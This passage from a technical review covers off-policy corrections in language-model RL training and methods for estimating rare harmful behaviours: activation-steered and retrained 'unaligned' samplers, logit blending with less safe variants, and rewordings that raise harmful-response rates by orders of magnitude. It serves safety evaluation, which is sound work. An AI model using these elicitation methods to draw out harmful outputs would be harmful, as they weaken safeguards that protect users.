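Before training, accuracy was 8.2% for the smaller model and 33.4% for the larger, so several runs with a stale sampler ended with lower accuracy than they started with.

With the 8-bit sampler, either correction was enough. The numerical discrepancy hardly changed during training, so its effect on each update was roughly constant. Lag is different because the trainer causes it, and a biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. To test for this feedback, Li and colleagues repeated some runs at half the learning rate and measured the gap between how far score centering and importance sampling moved the model. The gap grew faster than in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps, which is the growth a constant bias would produce. A curve with a squared term explained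 98.7% of the variation, compared with 90% for a straight line.

Importance sampling interrupts the feedback only while the ratios remain fairly even. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11. From that step, the model moved away from the on-policy runs, and by step 30 it was 152 times as far from them as they were from each other. Copying the weights at this threshold reduced the final distance from 115 to 2.6. This supports monitoring the effective sample size, but all the experiments used a threshold of one half, so they don't show whether 0.4 or 0.7 would work as well.

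DLC without the copying step produced a more worrying failure. Two of its three runs on Qwen3-1.7B collapsed to answers of about 26 tokens, yet their distance from the on-policy models still looked normal. That distance was computed after prefixes from the initial model, which almost never starts the kind of response affected by the collapse, so the problem was visible only in the trained model's own responses. In the collapsed runs, about 90% of the KL divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.1%, compared with at most 14% before the collapse.

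Forty steps without an update is an extreme test, so a more realistic one on Qwen3-1.7B gave the sampler new weights after every step, with a lag of at most four versions. Importance sampling then reached 52.9%, DLC 55.9% and on-policy training 56.8%, while training without correction ended at zero. On Qwen3-8B with the fully stale sampler, importance sampling (51.0%) did slightly better than DLC (49.6%). These are single runs scored on 64 test puzzles, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better.

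DLC is also slow. A step on Qwen3-1.7B took 113 seconds, compared with 50 for on-policy training, although about 19 of the 113 seconds were avoidable. A stale sampler is meant to save time by generating responses while the trainer works, but this experiment didn't measure that saving.

### Do the corrections prevent collapse or postpone it?

Results from much longer runs are less encouraging. In *Beyond Precision* (February 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base trained on mathematics problems collapsed after about 300 steps, just as the mismatch between its two engines rose sharply. Importance-sampling corrections prolonged training, but most of the corrected runs eventually collapsed too, and more completely than the uncorrected one. Only truncated token-level weights avoided a collapse. Li and Liu's analysis would suggest the opposite, since token-level weights have the largest theoretical bias.

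The paper also found that lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. If the mismatch were ordinary rounding noise, the learning rate shouldn't matter. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that training moves the model into regions where small rounding differences have larger effects. Li and colleagues measured a constant discrepancy, but their runs stopped at step 40, so their result doesn't contradict this explanation.

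The recommended remedy lowers the learning rate and doesn't change the importance weights. Average response length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, well before the collapse. The method uses this jump as a warning and starts halving the learning rate at about 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurred. Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base both then trained stably, but the rule was fitted to these two related models and may not hold for others.

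Yu and colleagues show why correcting with exact token ratios can be worse than not correcting at all. In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, a few tokens had such large ratios that the bound on the gradient's squared error was more than 20 times the bound without correction. The ratios therefore need a cap, but a fixed cap affects tokens unequally, depending on their probability. With a cap of 2, a token with probability 0.5 reaches the cap when the odds from the two engines differ by a factor of 3, whereas a token with probability 0.99 reaches it only when they differ by a factor of 101.

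They instead cap each ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability for the token and λ is a constant. This allows the same difference in odds at every level of confidence. The method had the highest average accuracy of those tested on five mathematics benchmarks with three mixture-of-experts models. For very confident tokens, the gap between the cap and 1 was smaller than the precision of the stored logprobs, and average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0% when they set no minimum gap.

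In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (July 2026) adapt rejection sampling to try to avoid weights for most tokens. Their method accepts each sampled token with probability r_t/M, where r_t is the token's ratio π/μ and M is the largest such ratio of any token at that position. Accepted tokens have exactly the distribution that π would have produced after the same prefix, so they get a weight of 1. Rejected tokens keep r_t as their weight.

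The paper claims that this introduces no bias, which is true of the accepted tokens alone but not of the mixture of accepted and rejected tokens. Suppose μ gives tokens A and B probability 0.5 each, and π gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so M is 1.6. The method accepts every A and a quarter of the B's, so 80% of the accepted tokens are A, which matches π. But the rejected B's still count, each with a weight of 0.4, and this lowers A's share of the total weight to 65%. The average weight is 0.775 instead of 1, and in general it is 1 − χ²/M.

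The theoretical argument for the method has a similar gap. Its bound on the error shrinks as more weights move to 1 and reaches zero when every weight is 1, even though setting every weight to 1 applies no correction.

The results were nevertheless good. The following averages are for Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO and DAPO are common training algorithms that ignore tokens whose ratios have moved too far, and CISPO caps the ratios, much like truncated importance sampling.

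| Treatment of token ratios | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ratios | 47.3% |
| Exact ratios | 48.1% |
| GRPO | 49.1% |
| DAPO | 51.2% |
| Acceptance test with exact ratios | 51.8% |
| CISPO | 54.4% |
| Acceptance test with DAPO | 55.1% |

The acceptance test improved every algorithm Li, Li and colleagues added it to, and it kept its advantage when they reused each batch for up to 16 updates. Reuse still lowered accuracy, with or without the test. The test beat a simple cap by only 0.7 points. The gains most likely come from lower variance, since the test replaces many uneven weights with 1.

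### From training to evaluation

A biased gradient can still improve the model, and the next batch gives the trainer a chance to correct errors. Evaluation has no such later correction, so any bias goes directly into the reported rate, and a method that trains good models may still measure them poorly. Token-level weights, geometric means and the mixed weights of the acceptance test are all such methods. Token-level weights and the mixed weights also can't be applied directly to a score for a whole response, because such a score is not a sum over tokens.

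Learning-rate schedules and the feedback between lag and bias matter only in training, because both policies are fixed in an evaluation. As we saw earlier, a per-token effective sample size of one half is not a guide for evaluation either.

Prefix weights carry over to language models. If a classifier can tell from the first 20 tokens of a 500-token response whether it is a refusal, the other 480 ratios are unnecessary. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token and normal log-weights, the effective sample size is 67% of the actual sample size when only 20 tokens are weighted, compared with 0.005% for all 500. This works only if the score depends on just those 20 tokens. Otherwise, a response that starts with a refusal and then complies would be counted as a refusal.

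Rejection sampling is also valid for evaluation if it applies to whole responses and discards the rejected ones. In the A/B/C example it accepts every C, 44% of the B's and 5.6% of the A's, which leaves 100 of 1,000 responses in π's proportions. Reweighting gives a larger effective sample size, 327, but rejection sampling yields responses that a human can read as if π had written them. For long responses, the largest weight is usually unknown and far too high for rejection sampling to be practical.

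The collapsed DLC runs are another reason to check an estimate against a few fresh responses from the target policy, because nothing measured on the old model's text revealed the collapse.

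## Choosing the sampling policy to measure rare behaviours

The corrections in the last section use existing samples. A team with access to the model can also choose the sampling policy, and for a rare behaviour this choice often matters more than the choice of estimator. Sampling from the target policy restricted to the behaviour would give an estimate with zero variance, but nobody can use that policy directly, so practical methods approximate it.

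### The zero-variance policy, token by token

Write π_A for this ideal policy, as before, and θ for the behaviour's rate under π, which is also the weight of every sample from π_A. To write text, the ideal policy has to choose one token at a time. Let g(prefix) be the probability that π, continuing from that prefix, ends up showing the behaviour. The ideal next-token probability is

π_A(token | prefix) = π(token | prefix) × g(prefix, token) / g(prefix)

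Suppose responses have two tokens. The target begins with "Sure" 1% of the time and with "Sorry" 99% of the time. The next token is harmful with probability 10% after "Sure" and 0.01% after "Sorry". The rate θ of harmful responses is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.11%. The ideal sampling policy begins with "Sure" 91% of the time, because 91% of the target's harmful responses begin that way, and its second token is always harmful.

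Here g takes only two values, but for real text it is a sum over every possible continuation. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that even GPT-2 can write about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. They also point out that before the first token, g is the rate θ, so anyone who could compute g would already know θ. We could also sample from π_A by drawing responses from π and discarding the harmless ones, but this takes 1/θ draws on average per harmful response, which is what we wanted to avoid.

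### An altered model as the sampler

Angell and colleagues approximate the ideal policy with an altered copy of the target model. As the model runs, their software shifts its internal activations in a direction linked to the behaviour. The strength of the shift is adjustable, and the method needs no further training. Two other settings bring the sampler closer to the target:

- With mixing, the sampler draws each token from a weighted average of the two models' next-token distributions, in which the target has a share α.
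- With switching, the altered model writes the first few tokens and the target writes the rest.

Mixing keeps every token ratio at or below 1/α, which guarantees the support condition but not low variance. With α = 0.1, a single token's ratio can't exceed 10, but the weight of a 20-token response could in principle reach 10²⁰. A sampler that randomly picked one of the two models to write each whole response, with a 10% chance of picking the target, would keep the response's weight at or below 10.

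Switching to the target policy after the opening makes every later ratio equal to 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. This works well if the opening largely determines what follows. If the target often returns to a refusal after a harmful opening, many samples won't contain the behaviour being measured.

A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses but can still make the estimate worse. In the two-token example, suppose the altered model generates the first token and the target generates the second. The last column of the table gives the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of the weighted estimate, for the same number of samples.

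| How often the sampler begins with "Sure" | Harmful share of samples | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the target itself) | 0.11% | 1 |
| 24% | 2.4% | 6.5 |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.1 |
| 91% | 9.1% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.11 |

The loss comes from the few harmful responses that begin with "Sorry". They make up 9% of the harm under the target, but a strongly altered model almost never writes them, so the ones it does write get very large weights. If "Sorry" never led to harm, a sampler that began with "Sure" half the time would have a gain of 53 instead of 5.1.

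### Tuning the sampler with the cross-entropy method

Angell and colleagues choose the strength, the mixing share and the switching point with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. It looks for the sampler μ with the smallest KL(π_A‖μ), the divergence that roughly sets the sample size for a rare behaviour. This divergence can be written as

KL(π_A‖μ) = constant − mean under π_A of log μ(y|x)

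The constant doesn't depend on μ, so the best sampler is the one that gives the target's own harmful responses the highest average logprob. Nobody can sample from π_A to compute that average, but reweighting can estimate it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Generate trial responses, each with randomly chosen settings, and have the judge label them.
2. Weight each harmful response by its probability under π divided by its probability under the trial sampler.
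3. For each candidate setting, compute the weighted sum of −log μ(y|x) over the harmful responses, and keep the setting with the lowest sum.

Evaluating a candidate requires no new samples, only one pass through the model to score each trial response. However, the trial must contain some harmful responses. Otherwise the sum is zero for every candidate and the search cannot rank them. Yang and colleagues note this limitation for very rare events.

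Angell and colleagues describe the search as minimising the variance, but minimising the KL divergence can lead to different settings from minimising the variance. In the two-token example, the KL criterion selects the sampler that begins with "Sure" 91% of the time, for which the table shows no gain over direct sampling. This is because any sampler that chooses openings in the ideal proportions and then samples the rest from the target has exactly the same variance as direct sampling.

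The KL choice is still much better than direct sampling in a typical study. Its 1,000 samples include about 91 harmful responses that begin with "Sure" and give an estimate of about 0.10%, with a spread of about a tenth of that, against a true rate of 0.11%. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would produce one harmful response on average, and none in a third of studies. But in about one in 110 studies using the KL choice, the samples include a harmful "Sorry" response with a weight of 11, which makes the estimate about eleven times too high.

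### Results on harmful requests

The main test used the same 313 harmful requests and five open models as the direct-sampling baseline described earlier. For each model, Angell and colleagues tuned the sampler on 10% of the requests and then used it for all of them, with 1,000 weighted samples per request. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for example 500 to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. When they compared different strengths of alteration, the tuned sampler had the lowest squared error for every model.

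The agreement is convincing for rates of 1 in 1,000 or more, where 10,000 direct samples should contain at least ten harmful responses. At 1 in 10,000, the reference estimate from direct sampling is very uncertain.

The comparison also leaves out requests for which the direct samples contained no harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, this leaves about 56 of the 313 requests. It also inflates the reference rates of the rare cases that remain. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 draws. If it does, it enters the comparison with a reference rate at least ten times too high.

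The saving is measured in samples, not computing time. Each weighted sample also requires computing its probability under both models, and the tuning requires samples of its own.

Angell and colleagues ran a smaller test on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). They used 20 leading questions for each trait, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each response was coherent and showed the trait. Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer on these questions than hallucination.

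### Rewording a request, and estimates too small to check

Because these estimates took less compute, it was practical to test many wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 requests. Some rewordings changed the estimated rate of harmful responses by several orders of magnitude. The table below gives two examples, with the rewording that had the highest estimate for each model.

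| Request | Model | Original wording | Highest rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling supports the overall pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B was sampled 100 times for each wording, and it gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the highest-rated rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Testing only one wording per request can therefore give a badly wrong picture of how a model will respond to ordinary users.

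The lowest estimates have no such support. If 10,000 direct samples contain no harmful response, the 3/n rule allows any rate up to 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times higher than 5.0 × 10⁻¹². Measuring a rate that low directly with 10% relative error would take about 20 trillion samples. Reweighted estimates are also usually very low when they fail. The altered model may have written harmful responses that the target would almost never write, and missed the ones the target would write.

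The judge also limits these estimates, because in principle the method estimates how often the judge would flag the target's responses, including by mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in a billion, the true flagged rate would be about 200 times higher than 5.0 × 10⁻¹². A sampler that rarely writes refusals would probably miss those mistakes. It is safer to conclude that the rate is too low to measure with this sample than to report such a precise figure.

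The method requires access to the model's weights, because the alteration acts on internal activations. Angell and colleagues didn't study samplers that need less access, leaving them to future work. They tested only single-turn requests and models that don't reason before answering.

### Training a sampler for much rarer events

Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead of its activations. Their Iterative Unalignment method trains a copy of the model on a smooth stand-in for the event, which provides a useful training signal even when no response shows the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original at each token, and the method adjusts this penalty during training according to the effective sample size.

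They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Each event had an independently estimated reference probability, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest family of events, with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, the error for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ was within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over events. That range is wide but still useful for telling one in a billion from one in a million.

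This is the strongest evidence so far that reweighting can work for very rare events in language models. However, Yang and colleagues chose events they could verify, and harmful advice in a long response can take many more forms. The effective sample size also can't show whether there are forms of the behaviour that the trained copy never produces.

### Reweighting inputs instead of outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a related problem in which only the input is random. The model always outputs its most probable next token, and the aim is to estimate how often a random input leads to a particular token. The paper's importance-sampling methods oversample inputs that raise that token's score, then reweight by the inputs' probabilities. This requires a known formula for the probability of every input, which real user traffic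 doesn't have.

The experiments used models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions. The target tokens had true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, while the reference rates came from 4.3 billion random inputs. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, even that many inputs contain only about four events.

Importance sampling generally did better than activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often values drawn from it would produce the token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't have to find an input that triggers the behaviour.

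*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the result of the comparison depends on how it treats errors. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true rates, which would be unknown in practice.

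Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also propose an estimator that splits a rare event into stages, since six successive steps of 1 in 10 are easier to estimate than a single probability of one in a million. This estimator did better than the best extrapolation method on two of the three models when both kinds of error counted about equally. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* also uses stages, but needs only a model's outputs.

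### Markov chains and umbrella sampling

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary response and changes it repeatedly, without building an altered model. At each step, the method cuts the current text at a random point, has the original model write a new ending, and decides whether to keep the change, with a preference for higher scores. If the strength of this preference is 1 per point of score, the method always accepts a higher score and accepts a drop of two points with probability e⁻² ≈ 14%. Over many steps, this Markov chain produces responses from the original model's distribution multiplied by an exponential function of the score, the same form as the reward-defined targets discussed earlier.

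The strength of the preference increases in ten stages. Responses from a weak stage overlap with ordinary text, while those from a strong stage reach far into the tail. Umbrella sampling combines the responses from all the stages and uses their overlaps to estimate the unknown scale factors. The original model's probabilities cancel, so the basic method needs only completions and scores.

The experiments used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and measured how often it writes text that is unusually hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the chains reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, and their intervals in the tails were much narrower. Some of the tail estimates still changed substantially when the chains ran for twice as long, so Dorman and colleagues think they are probably accurate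 only to within an order of magnitude. The chains also revealed an odd failure in which the model repeated "ru" dozens of times and gave the result a high probability.

Readability suits this method because it changes gradually. For a yes-or-no event, almost every change leaves the score at zero, so the score can't guide the chain towards the event. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a smooth substitute score instead. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on their own events, it found no examples of any event with a verified probability below about 10⁻⁵. A chain that makes small changes to one text can easily miss a separate group of responses that show the event.

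### Continuing the most promising responses

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw every token from the original model but devote more of the sampling to promising beginnings. The method, which comes from protein simulations, generates many responses in parallel, pauses at checkpoints and groups similar partial responses. Within each group, it then copies some responses and drops others, keeping the group's total weight the same.

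Suppose there are 1,000 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look promising. The software might continue 500 copies drawn from those ten and 500 drawn from the other 990. Each promising copy has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If 25 of these copies turn out harmful and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 25 × 0.00002 = 0.05%. But the 500 promising copies share only ten beginnings, so they contain less information than 500 independent responses.

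The estimate is unbiased however the software groups the responses, but poor grouping increases the variance. The best version groups responses by the model's internal representations at first and by the score of the partial text later. A simpler version uses only the score, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

In a test with toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, the average estimate over 40 runs from one of the best versions was within 1% of the reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The average from Liu and colleagues' implementation of Angell and colleagues' method was off by 35%. This difference is well within the noise, because individual runs varied by more than the rate itself and the reference rate is based on only about 13 events.

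The spread of the runs is more informative. Liu and colleagues calculate a gain over direct sampling of 2.2 for their best version and 0.4 for the version that used only the score. Applying the same formula to the spread they report for Angell and colleagues' method gives 0.6, worse than direct sampling. But direct sampling with the same budget would return zero in about 84% of runs, compared with 11% for Angell and colleagues' method and 3% for the best version of the ensemble. As in the two-token example, a typical run can be much more useful than you would expect from the variance.

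Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to larger models, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. The three Llama-3.1-8B examples in the main results had rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the behaviours were not rare. For a disinformation request with a rate of 2.6%, direct sampling would have a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, about the same as the ensemble's spread of 0.52.

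The implementation of Angell and colleagues' method was less accurate than the ensemble on all three. However, its sampler gave harmful answers to the disinformation request in only 2.3% of samples, slightly less often than the unaltered model. The result for that request isn't a fair test of the approach, which needs a sampler that makes the behaviour more common.

The ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event nearly seven times as common, and reused the old samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58% because its sampler concentrated on the original event. The error of one ensemble version fell from 4% to 1%. Reweighting remains unbiased if the sampler can produce the newly included responses, but their weights may be very large.

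### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a blog post from May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri avoid weights. They blend the logits (raw next-token scores) of a model and a less safe variant, using a setting α that runs from 0 for the variant to 1 for the original model. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. On the prompts they examined, the logarithm of this rate was roughly linear in α once the rate was below 50%, so they extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

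Suppose the model complies 30% of the time at α = 0.4, 3% at 0.5 and 0.3% at 0.6. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, so extrapolating four more steps to the original model (α = 1) gives an estimate of 3 in 10 million.

The estimate is accurate only if the line stays straight as far as α = 1. Suppose the model can also comply in another way, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 for every α. This would barely change the three measurements, but the true rate at α = 1 would be about 300 times the estimate. More samples at the same values of α would make the line more precise but would not correct the error.

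The experiment used Qwen3-4B and the 200 standard harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set. Pernice and Aranguri kept the prompts that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, then split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They compared methods by AUROC (called AUC in the earlier tests for changed models), which is the chance that a method scores a prompt with some compliance higher than one with none. Extrapolation matched the AUROC of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat importance sampling.

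This result concerns ranking, not the accuracy of the estimated rates. If every estimate were 1,000 times too high, the AUROC would be the same. The method could be very useful for deciding which prompts deserve more testing, but a 30-fold saving in ranking doesn't imply a 30-fold saving in measuring how often a model will fail. The post includes plots of the extrapolated rate against the direct one for individual prompts, but the headline comparison doesn't measure the difference between them.

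The importance-sampling baseline was also weak. It drew every response from the fully altered model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The experiment therefore shows that extrapolation ranks prompts better than an untuned form of reweighting, but not that it beats Angell and colleagues' method. The experiment also used only one 4-billion-parameter model, so the evidence is limited.

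### Comparing the guarantees

The methods differ in what they assume and in how rare an event anyone has checked them on.

| Method | Source of samples | Unbiased? | Main risk | Rarest rates with a direct or independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Altered activations, mixed with the target | Yes | Misses some forms of the behaviour | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrained copy | Yes, once training ends | Same | About 1 in a billion |
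| Wu and Hilton | Altered input distribution | In principle | Finds no triggering input | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens |
| Dorman and colleagues | Repeated rewriting by the original model | Only in the limit of long chains | Chain never reaches the event | About 1 in a million, from 4.2 million direct samples |
| Liu and colleagues | Original model | Yes | Drops beginnings that would have led to the event | About 1 in 80,000 |
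| Pernice and Aranguri | Blends of two models | No | Trend bends | About 1 in 100,000, mainly for ranking |

An unbiased method can still be wrong in almost every study. A method that returns zero in 999 studies out of 1,000 and 1,000 times the true rate in the other is unbiased, but a team that runs one study will almost certainly conclude that the model is safe. Extrapolation is not guaranteed to be unbiased, but it can give a better estimate, because a typical error of a factor of three is far less harmful than a false zero.

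A team can combine the two approaches by extrapolating from small α, then reweighting responses from a blend closer to the original model. The blended models can serve as sampling policies because the software computes both models' next-token probabilities as it generates each response. If the two estimates disagree, either the trend is not linear or the weights are unreliable. Agreement makes the estimate more credible, although both methods could still miss a kind of misbehaviour that the blends and the less safe variant produce too rarely to appear in the samples.

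## Estimating from outputs alone

Many commercial models return text without logprobs, so an outsider can't compute importance weights for them. Most of the methods in the last section also need the model's weights or logits. The outsider can still choose prompts, sample responses and score them, but counting alone can't establish a rate below the 3/n bound. Doing so requires a better choice of prompts or an assumption about outputs that weren't sampled.

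### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 for engineering failures, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It requires a known distribution of prompts and a severity score that can rise gradually, such as the length of a response. It works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the distribution and score the model's responses.
2. Set a threshold that the top 100 responses reach. A random prompt then reaches it with probability of about 0.1.
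3. Make small random changes to those 100 prompts, and keep a change only if the new response still reaches the threshold. With a suitable rule for proposing changes, this gives 1,000 prompts that follow the original distribution restricted to prompts above the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the current set reaches the target severity, then count that fraction.

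The probability of the target event is the product of the steps:

P(target) = P(threshold 1) × P(threshold 2, given threshold 1) × … × P(target, given the last threshold)

If three steps each have probability 0.1, and 20 of 100 responses in the final set reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. Direct sampling would need 5,000 prompts on average to produce one such event.

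### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models in a method called RareTrap. The main difficulty is making small changes to a prompt while keeping track of the prompt's probability. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small surrogate model, where each token has a position. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. A small change to the numbers moves the points slightly and may replace some of the tokens. The model under test receives only the resulting text.

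The study measured two ways of wasting computing time: writing at least 20,000 tokens, and extreme repetition, scored by how few distinct sequences of two, three and four tokens a response contains. It covered ten open-weight models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length only. The table shows some of the length results.

| Model | Surrogate | Target length | Estimated probability | Responses used |
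|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 | 100% | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Itself | 20,000 | 55% | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 | 0.93% | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 6,000 | 0.023% | 3,700 |

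The "as few as 200 evaluations" in the paper's abstract were enough only when at least 10% of prompts triggered the behaviour. This was true of 16 of the 40 runs on open models, and in those runs RareTrap simply reported the direct frequency. Rarer events took between 1,900 and 3,700 responses.

In the last row of the table, the thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, and finally the target of 6,000. The estimate of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ is the product of three steps of 0.1 and a final fraction of 233 in 1,000. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the estimate's relative error would be about 17%. The true error is probably larger, because many prompts descend from the same few starting points. Even so, 3,700 direct samples would contain only 0.9 events on average, and 42% of the time they would contain none.

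Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. Like the Markov chains in the last section, subset simulation can miss a separate group of severe responses.

The results are rates under an artificial distribution of prompts. The formula doesn't require the 40 tokens to form a sentence, and real users rarely send such text. Changing the surrogate changed Nemotron-Nano-9B's estimate by a factor of nearly 60. Changing the formula also affected the results. Qwen3.5-9B's median response was 2,369 tokens with a version that ignored the layout of the embedding space, but reached the cap of 20,003 with RareTrap's version.

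The open models also used greedy decoding, so each prompt had one fixed response and the probability reflects only the random choice of prompt. The two commercial models used their providers' default random sampling, so their figures reflect randomness in both prompts and responses. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reflect the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the initial prompts. RareTrap is therefore best for comparing models under one surrogate, or one model before and after a fix, and can't predict how often users will see the behaviour.

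### Forecasting the riskiest of many queries

A deployed model receives far more queries than any test set contains, and the riskiest of them will probably be riskier than any in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much riskier. They measure, for each test query, the probability p that a response shows the behaviour being forecast, then extrapolate the upper tail of these probabilities to a larger number of queries.

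The extrapolation uses the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above a high threshold falls roughly linearly as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest test queries. Under this fit, −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. In the following made-up example, the factor is two.

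| Number of queries | −log p of the riskiest | p of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

The main experiments used up to 100,000 model-written queries for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The study measured the risk of a query in three ways, only one of which works from outputs alone.

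| Risk of a query | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Probability of one particular harmful sentence | Logprobs for a submitted text |
| Probability of the key word in that sentence, after the words before it | Logprobs, and the ability to supply the start of a response |
| Share of responses that contain the key word anywhere | Repeated samples |

For the probability of a particular sentence, tail forecasts that extrapolated from 100 to 1,000 queries to between 10,000 and 90,000 were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The tail forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so given their average error, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

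Forecasts of the fraction of queries that would exceed a given risk were better. Jones and colleagues used keyword probabilities to predict this fraction to within a factor of about six on average, even though too few test queries had exceeded the chosen level to measure it directly.

The version that needs only repeated samples was tested on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, 10,000 queries and usually 100 responses to each. Its forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in three quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether that risk would exceed 50%.

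This task was easier because the riskiest queries already produced the behaviour often enough to count. With 100 responses per query, the smallest nonzero rate that can be observed is 1%. A query with no events gets an estimate of zero, which has no logarithm, so it can't be used to fit the line. When fewer than ten queries had a nonzero rate, Jones and colleagues sampled 500 responses per query instead. Sampling can therefore show how the risk of an observed behaviour grows with more queries, but it can't forecast a behaviour that hasn't appeared. Logprobs can, because they can be used to measure tiny probabilities even when the behaviour never appears in the samples.

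Angell and colleagues criticise the earlier work's measures of risk as hand-crafted proxies and use their own reweighted estimates of harm instead. Both approaches assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption, which Jones and colleagues didn't test.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

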